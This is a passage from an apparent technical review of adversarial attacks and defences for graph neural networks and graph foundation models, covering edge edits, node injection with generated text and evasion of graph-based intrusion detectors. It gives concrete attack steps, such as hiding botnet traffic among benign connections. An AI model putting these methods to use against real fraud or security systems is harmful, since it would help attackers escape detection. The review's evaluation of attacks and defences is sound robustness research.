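Kumar and Mishra's headline count of three reached models, those with a peak loss above one half, covers GraphAny, ZeroG and OFA. It ignores the two older edge attacks that they ran on OpenGraph as baselines, designing the edits on an ordinary GCN. On PubMed the results were:

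| Edges changed | Kumar and Mishra's attack | Projected gradient descent | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6% | 25% | 3% |
| 10% | −1% | 48% | −1% |
| 20% | 30% | 63% | 6% |

With 20% of the edges edited, projected gradient descent removed 63% of OpenGraph's accuracy, more than twice the 30% in the main table. By Kumar and Mishra's own criterion, the count should be four. They acknowledge that the older attacks are stronger on OpenGraph, but they left the peak and the count unchanged.

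The correction also raises OpenGraph's ratio from 30% to 64%, but it does not change the count by mean loss. Under the strongest attack on each dataset, OpenGraph loses 25% on Cora, 26% on CiteSeer and 63% on PubMed, a mean of 38%. AnyGraph's 47% is close to the threshold too, and a somewhat better attack might push it over. Training on a graph does not reliably protect a model, since AnyGraph had trained on Cora and still lost 40% there.

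### How large is an internal edit?

The 99% bound depends on how far the experimenter may move the vectors. Kumar and Mishra increased the distance until the damage levelled off, which took edits of 20% to 160% of a vector's length. Edits of that size would break most classifiers. Suppose one class's vectors point east and another's point north, all with length 1. The boundary runs north-east, and the shortest edit that moves a vector from the first class across it is about 71% of the vector's length. An edit of that size can work even if the model has no flaw.

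They therefore ran the same test on nine plain graph neural networks, three architectures on each of three citation networks. These lost half their accuracy when the edits reached between 48% and 70% of the vector's length, averaging 61%. As a second control, they trained simple classifiers on the foundation models' own vectors and attacked those.

| Model | Edit that removes half the accuracy (share of vector length) | Simple classifier on the same vectors |
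|---|---|---|
| Plain graph neural networks | 61% | – |
| GraphAny | 62% | – |
| AnyGraph | 56% | – |
| GFT | 55% | 60% |
| ZeroG and OFA | 14% | 13% for OFA, lower for ZeroG |
| OpenGraph, Cora | 15% | 4% and 9% |
| OpenGraph, CiteSeer | 9% | 3% and 5% |

GraphAny, AnyGraph and GFT are about as fragile as ordinary networks. OpenGraph's average of 12% is far lower. Kumar and Mishra attribute this low average to vectors that are long compared with the differences between classes. For example, if one class is at (10, 1) and the other at (10, −1), an edit of length 1 moves a vector from either class to the boundary, although the vector's length is just over 10.

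These numbers do not support Kumar and Mishra's conclusion that OpenGraph is the only special case. ZeroG and OFA break at 14%, almost as early as OpenGraph. Kumar and Mishra discount this because a simple classifier on the same text vectors breaks just as early, which they take to mean that the weakness lies in the vectors and not in the decoder. But simple classifiers on OpenGraph's vectors break even earlier than OpenGraph does, so by the same reasoning its weakness also lies in the vectors. Either all three models have a fragile shared representation, or none has a decoder that adds to the fragility.

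Kumar and Mishra expected models to be fragile because they compress every graph into a few dimensions, but found the opposite pattern among the three models they compared. OpenGraph, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, breaks first, while GraphAny, whose vectors have 21, breaks last. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also casts doubt on compression as the cause. Narrowing a layer of an image classifier lowered its accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures, but its resistance to adversarial edits was low at every width.

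### Why edge edits barely move OpenGraph's vectors

OpenGraph's vectors are easy to break from inside, but edge edits are a poor way to move them. With $\bar A=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ as the adjacency matrix scaled by the nodes' link counts, Kumar and Mishra write the table of vectors as

$$E=\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bar A^{\,l}\Big)\,\mathrm{LN}\big(U\sqrt{\Sigma}+V\sqrt{\Sigma}\big),\qquad \bar A\approx U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

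The second equation is a singular value decomposition. It breaks the matrix into patterns of links, such as a group of papers that cite one another, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each pattern. OpenGraph keeps only the strongest patterns. $U$ and $V$ hold how much each node takes part in each pattern, LN rescales each node's row to a standard size, and the sum on the left averages the result over paths of up to $L$ links. Xia and colleagues' formula places the $U$ and $V$ tables side by side, whereas Kumar and Mishra add them and found that their version reproduces the real model's vectors almost exactly.

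One false link hardly changes a strong pattern that thousands of links support, and the averaging dilutes the link's effect further. According to Kumar and Mishra, editing a fifth of the edges moved OpenGraph's vectors by less than 5% of their length, while halving its accuracy required moving them by 12%.

An edit can do more if two patterns have nearly equal strength, because a small change can then rotate one into the other. For example, an edit that adds a connection of 0.01 between patterns with strengths of 1.0 and 0.9 turns them by about 6 degrees, but the same edit turns them by about 44 degrees if the strengths are 1.000 and 0.999. Ordinary gradient attacks on OpenGraph miss this effect because differentiating through the decomposition is numerically unstable. Kumar and Mishra's first attack therefore held the patterns fixed, and its edits slightly improved the model's accuracy.

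Their spectral attack adds the missing part by hand. If $q_k$ is a pattern and $\lambda_k$ its strength (with a sign), an edit $d\bar A$ changes the pattern by

$$dq_k=\sum_{m\neq k}\frac{q_m^{\top}\,d\bar A\,q_k}{\lambda_k-\lambda_m}\,q_m.$$

The attack works as follows:

1. Compute how the decoder's loss changes with each node's vector.
2. For every possible link, use the formula to estimate how adding or removing it would rotate the patterns and move the vectors.
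3. Set a minimum for the denominators, so that nearly equal strengths don't produce enormous estimates.
4. Multiply the two results to score each link, and flip the links with the highest scores.

By editing 10% of the edges, the attack removed 15% of OpenGraph's accuracy, compared with 3% for random edits. With twice as many edits, the attack removed only 16%, while random edits removed 9%.

The formula assumes small rotations, which is wrong for real graphs. The typical gap between neighbouring strengths in OpenGraph's matrix is about 0.0004. In the example with a gap of 0.001, the formula predicts a rotation of 10 radians, more than a full turn, but the true rotation is 44 degrees. Large rotations between patterns of equal strength are also mostly harmless, because any rotated pair describes the same links equally well. Kumar and Mishra got a different set of patterns each time they repeated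 the decomposition, but the decoder's output stayed the same. On OpenGraph, small gaps seem to protect the model from this attack, although their theory treats small gaps as a source of fragility.

The spectral attack was presented as the first realizable attack to do clear damage to OpenGraph. However, Metattack, also editing 10% of edges, removed 16% of OpenGraph's accuracy on Cora and 18% on CiteSeer, using edits designed on a GCN. As with text encoders, false links seem to do harm however a model represents them, so the attacker may not need to know about the decomposition.

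### Can anything predict which models are reachable?

Kumar and Mishra propose a simple rule for how much editing a node can withstand. Let $m_i$ be the distance from node $i$'s vector to the nearest boundary between classes, and let $\kappa_i$ be the distance towards that boundary that the attacker gains per unit of budget. They call $\kappa_i$ the carrier gain. For small edits, the budget needed to change the node's class is

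$$b_i=\frac{m_i}{\kappa_i},$$

and an attacker with budget $B$ per node changes every node for which $m_i\le\kappa_iB$. Suppose three nodes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from the boundary, and each unit of budget moves a vector by 2. They need budgets of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, so a budget of 0.2 changes two of them.

The rule is sound for small edits, but using it requires estimating $m$ and $\kappa$ without running the attack. Kumar and Mishra tried three measures.

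| Measure | Outcome | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ÷ (decoder sensitivity × vector length) | Internal edit needed to remove half the accuracy | 0.65 (11 cases) |
| Carrier gain | Input loss | 0.72 (across models and datasets) |
| Clean accuracy above chance | Input loss | 0.01 (21 cases) |

The first measure divides the decoder's lead for the correct class by how quickly that lead can change as the vector moves. For a linear decoder with two classes, this equals the distance to the decision boundary, so some correlation with the internal threshold is almost guaranteed. Nine of the eleven cases are plain networks. Without OpenGraph, the correlation falls to 0.53 and is no longer statistically significant.

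Another problem is that the 0.65 concerns edits made inside the model, while the abstract presents decoder sensitivity as a measure of how much of a model's fragility an outsider can exploit. Decoder sensitivity correctly identifies OpenGraph as the easiest model to break from inside, yet OpenGraph loses the least accuracy to input edits in the main table. The effect of an input edit depends just as much on how far it can move the vectors, which decoder sensitivity doesn't measure.

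Carrier gain does include it, but Kumar and Mishra estimate the gain from the initial slope of the loss-versus-budget curve and then compare it with the peak of the same curve. A curve that starts steeply will usually end high, so the correlation is partly circular. The gain's units are also arbitrary. A feature budget is a change to each entry, while an edge budget is a share of the links, and expressing that share as a percentage would divide OpenGraph's gain by 100 and leave GraphAny's unchanged. Kumar and Mishra acknowledge both problems and use carrier gain to describe the results, not to explain them. They also report a correlation of 0.90 across "the six models", although GFT has no carrier gain. Ranking the other five by mean input loss gives exactly 0.90.

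Headroom, or clean accuracy above chance, does not correlate with the accuracy lost to input attacks alone. Over 29 combinations of model and dataset, models with less headroom lost more, with a correlation of −0.53, but that set also included internal attacks, and the text models, whose accuracy was already low, lost everything to internal edits. Within OpenGraph, the three citation networks follow the expected order, but three values would do so by chance one time in six.

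Nobody has therefore shown how to predict a foundation model's input losses without attacking it.

### Does damage carry over to other models and graphs?

Even if an attacker could move internal vectors, the same edit might not work on another model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this in a simple case. Let one model compute $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector and $w$ its output weights. A second model uses the vectors $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two give identical answers to every input:

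$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Any input edit therefore does the same harm to both models. But adding a displacement $\delta$ to the internal vector changes the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a quarter turn in the plane and $\delta$ points along $w$, the second model's output does not change. If $Q$ is instead a random rotation of vectors with $H$ entries, the second model's output typically changes by about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as much as the first's, which is 3% for 768 entries, and half the time the change has the opposite sign.

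Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Edits to the pictures worked nearly as well on classifiers they had not been designed against, while edits to internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Internal edits did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same original model, whose internal vectors were still closely aligned.

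Kumar and Mishra argue that a shared representation creates this kind of alignment between graphs. To test this, they designed one displacement on Cora and applied it to every node of other graphs within the same model. When the displacement could point in any direction, it removed 76% of the accuracy on Cora but only 6% on PubMed, no more than a random one. When they confined it to the sixteen main directions of the shared representation, it removed 51% on Cora and 22% on PubMed. In other tests, a displacement designed for ZeroG on Cora removed 72% of the model's accuracy on CiteSeer but 5% on Reddit, the same as a random one. Some attacks fail on ZeroG partly because it centres each graph's vectors before comparing them, which cancels any shift common to all nodes.

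These are internal edits, so they do not show that an outsider could harm many graphs at once. Kumar and Mishra did test transfer through real inputs, by designing edge edits on AnyGraph and applying them to OpenGraph, which uses a similar decomposition. At a budget of 20% of the edges, these edits removed 9% of OpenGraph's accuracy on Cora and 10% on CiteSeer, only two or three points more than random edits. Metattack's edits, designed on a plain GCN, removed 23% and 26% at the same budget. The comparison is imperfect because the AnyGraph edits aimed to disrupt link prediction, but it gives no sign that a model with a similar shared representation is a better surrogate than an ordinary graph neural network.

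## How much damage is left under the limits of a real system?

Most of the losses described so far came from attackers who could change the links or content of other people's records. Someone with a few accounts on a real system usually can't do that, but they can open more accounts, publish another paper or list another product. Node injection attacks make only additions of this kind.

### Adding nodes instead of editing them

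An injection attack leaves the original graph as it is and attaches new rows and columns to its two tables:

$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A & A_{\text{inj}}\\ A_{\text{inj}}^{\top} & 0\end{bmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{inj}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

$A_{\text{inj}}$ contains the links between old and new nodes, and $X_{\text{inj}}$ contains the new nodes' features. The zero means that the new nodes do not link to one another. The budget limits how many nodes the attacker may add and how many links each may have.

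An injection attacker can no longer delete links, but can create a false neighbour whose content points to the wrong class instead of having to find an existing one, as an edge attack does. New nodes also get the extra weight that a GCN gives to neighbours with few links. In the earlier example of a target with three neighbours, the obscure paper entered the first layer's sum with weight 0.26. A new node linked only to that target would have a weight of $1/\sqrt{5\times2}$, or 0.32.

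If the new node instead links to twenty such targets, its weight at each one falls to $1/\sqrt{5\times21}$, or 0.10, but its total weight across them rises to 1.95. An attacker who has few accounts and wants to lower accuracy everywhere therefore gains by giving each account many links. Some social networks require the other person to accept a link first, and these experiments do not include that limit.

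### From invented vectors to readable text

Early injection attacks on citation networks used made-up feature vectors, which nobody can upload as a paper. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced attacks that inject actual text. They trained a three-layer GCN on clean data and added the new nodes at test time. The attacker knew the graph and the training labels but not the victim model.

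The first approach optimises harmful vectors for the new nodes, then uses a separate model to search for texts that the encoder would map to those vectors. On Cora, the embeddings of the resulting texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended vectors. Keeping the intended vectors close to those of real papers raised this to 0.67, but the texts were still incoherent.

Their second method was to ask GPT-3.5 directly for misleading papers. One prompt was for text unlike the neighbours' texts, another was for papers on unrelated subjects such as sports, and a third was for papers that mixed several of the dataset's classes. These texts were readable but did little damage. The table shows the largest relative accuracy losses for a GCN with features from GTR, a language-model encoder.

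| Content of the new nodes | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented vectors | 64% | 56% |
| Text recovered from vectors | 25% | 33% |
| Text written from a prompt | 7% | 14% |

Their third method, WTGIA, works with word counts, where the link between text and vector is simple. A text that contains the chosen words and no others from the vocabulary reproduces the intended vector exactly. The attack has four steps:

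1. Start each new node with an empty word list, and use a surrogate's gradients to add the most harmful words up to a limit.
2. Ask a language model to write a short text that contains those words.
3. If the language model is open, block the vocabulary words that should not appear.
4. Check which words are missing, ask for corrections, and keep the version that uses the most.

On Cora, one version of WTGIA lowered the accuracy of a GCN using word counts from 86.5% to 48.3%, a relative loss of 44%. Its texts did about as much damage as injecting the intended word lists directly. The damage was smaller when the prompt also required the text to be about one of the dataset's subjects.

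A longer word list does more damage as a feature vector but is harder to turn into prose, so the language model leaves out a larger share of the words. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack worked best when the list contained about 10% of the 500-word vocabulary.

Requiring new nodes to resemble their targets does not prevent this. Suppose the target contains $k$ vocabulary words, the new text contains $m$, and their word lists must have a cosine similarity above $c$. The similarity is the number of shared words divided by $\sqrt{mk}$, so the number of words the attacker can take from other subjects is at most

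$$b=\max\big(\lfloor m-c\sqrt{mk}\rfloor,\ 0\big).$$

With $k=20$, $m=15$ and $c=0.1$, two shared words are enough, which leaves thirteen for the attacker.

### The same texts under another encoder

The 44% loss depends on the victim using word counts. Lei, Hu and colleagues gave the same WTGIA texts to a GCN with GTR features, and its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 78.2%, a loss of 10%. The texts recovered from GTR vectors lost even more of their effect when the victim used word counts instead. One set cut accuracy by 24% with GTR but only 2% with word counts, because many of its words were too unusual to be in the vocabulary.

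Edits to existing text had the same weakness. Lei and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark also includes injected text, conclude that the robustness of graph neural networks depends heavily on the encoder. But injected text keeps more of its effect than TextFooler's synonym swaps, probably because it changes the subject and not just the wording.

An injection attack also leaves the text of existing nodes unchanged, so a model that can classify from that text alone can still do so. A large language model prompted with a paper's text and its neighbours' texts scored 78.6% on Cora, and 74.8% after the WTGIA attack. Without any neighbours it scored 67.9%. The GCN with word counts scored 48% under attack, much worse than the language model did without using links. On PubMed the language model scored 89.8% with or without neighbours, so an attacker who can only add nodes has almost nothing to gain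 against it.

### Reinforcement learning with one new node

Three attacks from 2026 replace the surrogate with queries to the victim. The most economical in nodes is TIRBA, from *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, which attacks each target separately with one new node and one link. It proceeds as follows:

1. Query the victim and find the target's second most probable class.
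2. Average the features of nodes that the victim assigns to that class.
3. Generate features for the new node, pulled towards that average, and link it to the target.
4. Query the victim again, use the rise in its loss as a reward, and adjust the generator.

The paper presents TIRBA as a joint search over features and links. But in the main test, the only permitted link must go to the target, so the attack chooses only features. The next table converts the misclassification rates for a GCN into relative accuracy losses.

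| Dataset | TIRBA | Random new node |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55% | 5% |
| Cora-ML | 48% | 2% |
| CiteSeer | 62% | 8% |
| PubMed | 85% | 51% |

On the first three datasets, nearly all of the damage comes from choosing the right features. On PubMed, a random node with one link already removes half of the accuracy, probably because PubMed's feature values are small fractions and TIRBA's generator can produce values close to 1.

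These losses are upper estimates for an attacker who has to submit a document, because TIRBA produces vectors with fractional entries instead of text. It also penalises vectors that exceed the feature budget but doesn't rule them out. The results come from many separate attacks, so lowering accuracy on a thousand nodes at once in this way would take about a thousand fake nodes.

### Evolving nodes to damage training

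Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, attack the whole graph by adding nodes before training. Their method, GraphTextack, imitates evolution:

1. Create a set of candidate nodes at random, each with a list of links and a class.
2. Give each candidate the features of existing nodes from its class.
3. Add each candidate to the graph and measure how far the model's confidence changes for nodes within two links. Add a score for the candidate's PageRank, a measure of how central it is.
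4. Keep the best candidates, combine their links and classes, change some at random, and repeat.
5. Inject the winner and start again for the next node.

GraphTextack takes its features from the encoded texts of existing nodes and writes no new text. The nearest real equivalent would be resubmitting somebody else's abstract, which a duplicate check could catch.

The table gives relative accuracy losses for OFA, one of the foundation models discussed earlier. These results are more informative than the earlier zero-shot test because OFA's clean accuracy is much higher here. The last column shows results for a simple rule that attaches new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones.

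| Dataset | Clean (%) | GraphTextack, 1% new nodes | GraphTextack, 5% new nodes | Simple rule, 5% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 9% | 23% | 11% |
| PubMed | 71.7 | 15% | 41% | 29% |
| WikiCS | 76.3 | 6% | 20% | 8% |
| ArXiv | 75.4 | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Ogbn-products | 83.5 | 5% | 17% | 10% |

The simple rule does 40% to 70% of the damage that GraphTextack does, so a large part of the loss comes from the number of added nodes. That number is large even when the percentage is small. On ArXiv, adding 5% means about 8,500 fake papers, and adding 1%, which causes a loss of 5%, means about 1,700.

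Ma and colleagues report that GraphTextack significantly outperforms twelve other attacks. At the 5% budget, the strongest of the other attacks is within about one percentage point of it on every dataset, and WTGIA does slightly more damage on WikiCS. Several of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

### One query and thousands of faint links

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, need only one query, but it must return the model's outputs for every node. If $Z$ is the table of outputs and $S_v$ the table of link strengths between old and new nodes, their attack solves

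$$\max_{S_v}\ \|S_vS_v^{\top}Z\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|S_v\|_F^2\le\Delta^2.$$

The solution is $S_v=\Delta\,u_1v^{\top}$, where $u_1$ is the dominant eigenvector of $ZZ^{\top}$ and $v$ is any unit vector. This means the attacker finds the main pattern in the outputs and gives each existing node a link strength proportional to its part in that pattern. The attacker then sets negative strengths to zero.

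By default, the new nodes have no features of their own. They do harm by collecting their neighbours' features in the first layer and passing the mixture back in the second. The table shows relative losses on Cora with 135 new nodes (5%). SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear function, and GIN adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours without dividing by their number.

| Model | Chosen link strengths | Random link strengths |
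|---|---|---|
| SGC | 48% | 38% |
| GCN | 45% | 35% |
| GIN | 62% | 60% |
| GraphSAGE | 4% | 4% |

Random link strengths cause most of the damage, and with 1% new nodes they harm SGC slightly more than chosen strengths do on all three citation networks. The budget helps explain this because it limits the sum of the squared strengths. On Cora, it would allow about 625 links of strength 1. It would also allow links of strength 0.04 from every new node to every paper, with a total strength of about 15,000. Each paper would then receive more link strength from new nodes than from its real citations.

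A citation can't have a strength of 0.04, and a system could reject fractional links. Kohli and Sikdar recommend this kind of input check and leave better attacks with whole links to future work. Link strengths are legitimate in some systems, such as traffic forecasting, where they represent distances between road sensors, though few outsiders can add a sensor. The attack raised the average forecasting error on one traffic dataset from 1.79 to 2.62, but a rule based on nodes' link counts raised it to 2.91.

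GraphSAGE resists attack because it averages information from each node's neighbours. When Kohli and Sikdar made it sum that information instead, the accuracy it lost under attack rose from 3 percentage points to 49. Switching GIN from summing to averaging cut its accuracy loss from about 50 points to 5.

The averaging version is still vulnerable to unrealistic features. Copying features from real papers onto the new nodes raised GraphSAGE's accuracy loss to 8.6 points, and random word lists raised it to 7.4. Random fractions, which no paper could produce, raised it to 54.5, a near-total failure. Requiring valid features would therefore prevent most of this model's loss.

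### How much do the model's outputs help?

A company that hides its model's weights may still reveal the model's predictions or confidence scores. Kumar and Mishra report that, on text-based foundation models, an attack that reads only output scores does most of the damage of an attack with full access, using a few hundred queries per node. Attacking all 2,708 papers in Cora at 300 queries each would take about 812,000 queries, which a per-user query limit would make difficult.

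The count per node also suggests that this attack moves each node's own vector, since all nodes share the class descriptions. If so, the attack shows that an attacker can find a harmful direction to move the vector without seeing the weights, but it doesn't show that any text would move the vector that way.

GraphTextack measures more directly how much an attacker gains from the model's confidence scores. When Ma and colleagues removed the confidence term on WikiCS, leaving only PageRank to guide the search, the accuracy loss with 5% new nodes fell from 20% to 12%. About 60% of the damage therefore did not depend on the confidence scores. Removing PageRank instead made almost no difference.

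The confidence term is a crude guide because it counts any change, even a rise in confidence in the correct class. A search that rewarded only harmful changes might be more effective with the same queries.

How well an attack searches seems to matter more than whether it can query the victim model. In Kohli and Sikdar's tests on SGC, an attack that learned from repeated queries removed 9.8 points of accuracy on Cora, while one that used a surrogate model removed 28.3. In Ma and colleagues' tests, attacks designed on surrogates did almost as well as GraphTextack, which queries the victim. This gives little support to their argument that attackers do better to query the victim because surrogates cannot approximate language-model features well enough.

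Queries would also take more time and effort on a live system than in these experiments. GraphTextack scores each candidate using the model's confidence on a graph that already contains that candidate. On a social network, each candidate would require the attacker to create an account, link it to real users and wait for the system to process it.

### Hiding an intruder in ordinary traffic

Computer networks provide a test in which the attacker can act only by using the network in ordinary ways. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) study systems that treat each network address as a node and each connection as an edge. The model, a version of GraphSAGE, classifies connections as benign or malicious using their duration, size and similar data, along with the surrounding graph.

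Their attacker has taken over a machine inside the network but cannot see the model, its training data or its answers. The attacker also can't edit the graph, which the system builds from recorded traffic. What remains is to open connections:

- Harmless connections from the compromised machine to random others.
- Malicious connections from the compromised machine to random others.
- Harmless connections that involve machines not previously in the graph, which is the closest equivalent to node injection.

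Galli and colleagues simulated these attacks on two public collections of recorded traffic. They report the detection rate, which is the share of malicious connections that the system flags. Accuracy would be misleading because the data contain ten benign connections for every malicious one, so a system that missed every malicious connection would lose only about nine percentage points of accuracy.

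Adding harmless connections from the compromised machine did the most damage in nearly all cases. The detection rate for the Menti botnet fell from 100% on clean data to an average of 2.7% under attack. The tests added 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 connections. If the average covers those five settings, the detection rate was at most 13.5% in each, even with a single added connection.

The model classifies a connection partly by the other connections of the machines involved. If a machine has made only two connections and both are malicious, all the context for classifying them is suspicious. Adding twenty harmless connections reduces the malicious share to one in eleven. For the same reason, adding malicious connections can make the attack easier to detect, and detection often recovered once there were enough of them to form a recognisable pattern.

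Adding new machines was the least effective option, and it affected detection only when the attacker added more than a hundred. In the citation experiments, by contrast, a single new node could change a paper's class. The new machines don't necessarily connect to the compromised one, so they may leave its surroundings almost unchanged.

Menti is the most extreme case that Galli and colleagues highlight, and other types of attack were harder to hide. But it shows that an attacker can evade a graph model almost completely without seeing the model's outputs or submitting an impossible record.

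### When most adversarial examples break the rules

Other work on network security seems to suggest the opposite. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applied seven standard attacks to a classifier of connection records, then checked whether the altered records were possible. For example, a record that uses the TCP protocol cannot name a service that runs only on UDP, and a yes-or-no field must be 0 or 1.

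For the worst attack, 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. Removing invalid records reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. With one more complex network as the surrogate, four of the attacks produced no valid records.

These experiments used ordinary tables, not graphs, so the percentages do not transfer directly to the losses in earlier sections. The attacks also ignored the rules when creating examples. Grini and colleagues filtered out the invalid examples afterwards and did not let the attacker search again among valid ones, so a record that broke one rule counted as a failure even if a small correction would have made it both valid and harmful.

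*CaFA* shows how much this can matter, again on tables and with full access to the model. Its attack suits the mixed data types in tables, then adjusts the altered records to satisfy the rules. With one set of automatically learned rules, it produced records that were both valid and misclassified in up to 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. In a test on phishing pages, its altered records were also easier to turn into real web pages than those from earlier attacks.

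The text-injection experiments follow the same pattern. Designing vectors first and converting them to text afterwards removed more than half the attack's damage on Cora, while WTGIA, which chose words from the start, lost very little against the encoder it was designed for. Measuring accuracy loss without validity rules therefore probably overestimates the damage to a real system, but filtering the same attack's output afterwards probably underestimates it.

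### From benchmarks to running systems

Fraud and fake accounts are the usual reasons given for this research, but the experiments often use other data. The TIRBA paper describes an attacker who creates accounts to influence a decision system, but it tests the attack only on citation networks. It also cites a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues on fake-news detectors, which manipulated how users engage with a story. Ma and colleagues mention fake products and reviews, and their closest test uses a network that links products bought together. To add a link, an attacker would have to buy products together, and the attack budget does not count that cost.

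None of these experiments attacked a deployed graph model. Kumar and Mishra say they targeted no deployed system, and Galli and colleagues replayed recorded traffic. A deployed system may also limit queries, delay new accounts or remove them before they have an effect, and the experiments measured losses without those obstacles.

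## How much of the loss can defences prevent?

In the opening example on edge attacks, two false links to nodes that scored −2 outweighed three scores of +1. A defender can remove such links, use an average that outliers barely shift, train the model on attacked graphs, or look for signs of an attack and respond to them. Each approach prevents much of the loss on some datasets, but mostly in tests where the attacker did not know about the defence.

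### Dropping links between unlike nodes

GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik published in 2020, compares the vectors of each pair of linked nodes and ignores the link if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. The table shows its accuracy when Lei and colleagues edited 20% of the edges. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the attack, with RoBERTa features. Guardual and RUNG are other defences, explained below.

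| Dataset | GCN | GNNGuard | Guardual | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8 → 73.3 | 83.6 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 84.0 | 84.9 → 84.6 |
| PubMed | 88.8 → 82.9 | 90.2 → 90.1 | 89.8 → 89.5 | 90.7 → 90.7 |
| WikiCS | 84.9 → 31.5 | 83.0 → 83.0 | 84.5 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 82.7 |
| Photo | 86.5 → 57.4 | 83.1 → 63.0 | 79.8 → 73.8 | – |
| Computer | 89.2 → 55.1 | 82.4 → 63.1 | 77.4 → 71.3 | – |

GNNGuard loses no accuracy on Cora, but neither would a model that ignored every link. GNNGuard may ignore nearly all links on Cora, since it classified almost none of the rewritten papers correctly in the text attack, even though their neighbours could have helped. Its clean accuracy on Cora is also four points below the GCN's.

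How well the filter works depends on the text encoder. With word counts, GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora fell from 82.3% to 67.2%, because word counts separate true links from false ones less clearly. Lei and colleagues think earlier studies underrated GNNGuard because they used such features. Even with RoBERTa, a threshold that removes 80% of the links between classes on Photo also removes 60% of the links within classes.

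Guardual is Lei and colleagues' own extension of GNNGuard. Developers normally choose GNNGuard's threshold on clean validation data, where cutting links brings little benefit, so they tend to set it too low. Guardual instead picks the threshold $\tau$ that maximises

$$w\,P_{\text{keep}}(\tau)+(1-w)\,P_{\text{cut}}(\tau),$$

where $P_{\text{keep}}$ is the share of same-class links that survive and $P_{\text{cut}}$ is the share of cross-class links that the filter removes. It uses $w=0.7$ in training, to preserve most of the graph, and $w=0.5$ afterwards. On Photo, this gives thresholds of 0 and 0.476. Guardual's attacked accuracy was 10.7 points higher than GNNGuard's on Photo and 8.2 points higher on Computer, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 and 5.0 points lower.

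A defender can also filter the links before training, a step called graph purification. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* does this by removing every link between two nodes whose language-model vectors have a similarity below a threshold. The next table gives the accuracy of a GCN with features from TAPE, one of the encoders for which GPT-3.5 first writes an explanation of each text.

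| Dataset | Clean (%) | DICE (%) | DICE, purified (%) | Metattack (%) | Metattack, purified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| PubMed | 93.1 | 85.7 | 94.2 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| Ogbn-products | 85.9 | 81.0 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

Purification recovers all of the loss on PubMed and Tape-arxiv23 but almost none on Cora. This may be because purification can only delete links, so it cannot restore the genuine ones that DICE removed. The best threshold also varies between datasets.

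On PubMed, the purified graphs gave higher accuracy than the clean one. This suggests that some of PubMed's genuine links mislead the GCN and that purification would help even without an attack. The paper does not include a comparison with a purified clean graph, which would separate that benefit from protection against the attack. Two older defences in the same tests were erratic. SimPGCN, which adds links between nodes with similar features, raised accuracy after Metattack from 74.1% to 84.3% on PubMed but lowered it from 74.6% to 42.9% on Cora.

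### Averages that ignore outliers

The median of the five scores in the opening example is +1, although their mean is −0.2. Robust averaging applies the same idea to vectors. In RUNG, which Hou and colleagues published in 2024, each neighbour pulls a node's vector towards its own, but the pull weakens with distance. If $y$ is the distance between the two vectors, after an adjustment for their numbers of links, the strength of the pull is

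$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{y}{\gamma}\right).$$

In an ordinary mean, a neighbour's pull grows in proportion to its distance. In RUNG with $\gamma=2$, by contrast, neighbours at −2 have no pull on a node at +1, however many the attacker adds. RUNG also keeps each node's prediction close to an initial one made from the node's own features. This helps against false links but makes the model vulnerable to rewritten text, which lowered its accuracy on WikiCS from 84.4% to 48.1%.

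On WikiCS, with word counts as node features, RUNG scored 75.0% both before and after the edge attack that reduced the GCN from 81.9% to 20.4%. RUNG also lost little accuracy when Lei and colleagues injected about 120 papers into Cora, each with 17 links. It fell from 81.7% to 79.8%, while the GCN with word counts fell to 47.9% and GNNGuard to 61.3%.

Whether a defence is worth the clean accuracy it loses depends on how often attacks happen. If the graph is under attack a fraction $p$ of the time, average accuracy on Computer is $89.2-34.2p$ for the GCN and $77.4-6.1p$ for Guardual, so Guardual is better only if attacks are under way more than 42% of the time. On WikiCS, the threshold for RUNG to beat the GCN is 11% with word counts and 1% with RoBERTa features, where RUNG loses very little clean accuracy. A developer who cares more about the worst case than the average would accept a larger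 loss of clean accuracy.

Some apparent robustness comes from the attack itself. EvenNet, another defended network, uses only nodes that are an even number of links away. After HeuristicAttack poisoned the Instagram graph, EvenNet's accuracy with RoBERTa features rose from 67.1% to 81.1%. The attacker uses the true classes to link nodes of opposite classes, and because there are only two classes, two such links in a row lead back to a node of the original class. The false links therefore gave EvenNet information about the true classes. An attacker who expected EvenNet could easily avoid this.

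### Training on attacked graphs

Cui and colleagues write the objective of adversarial training as

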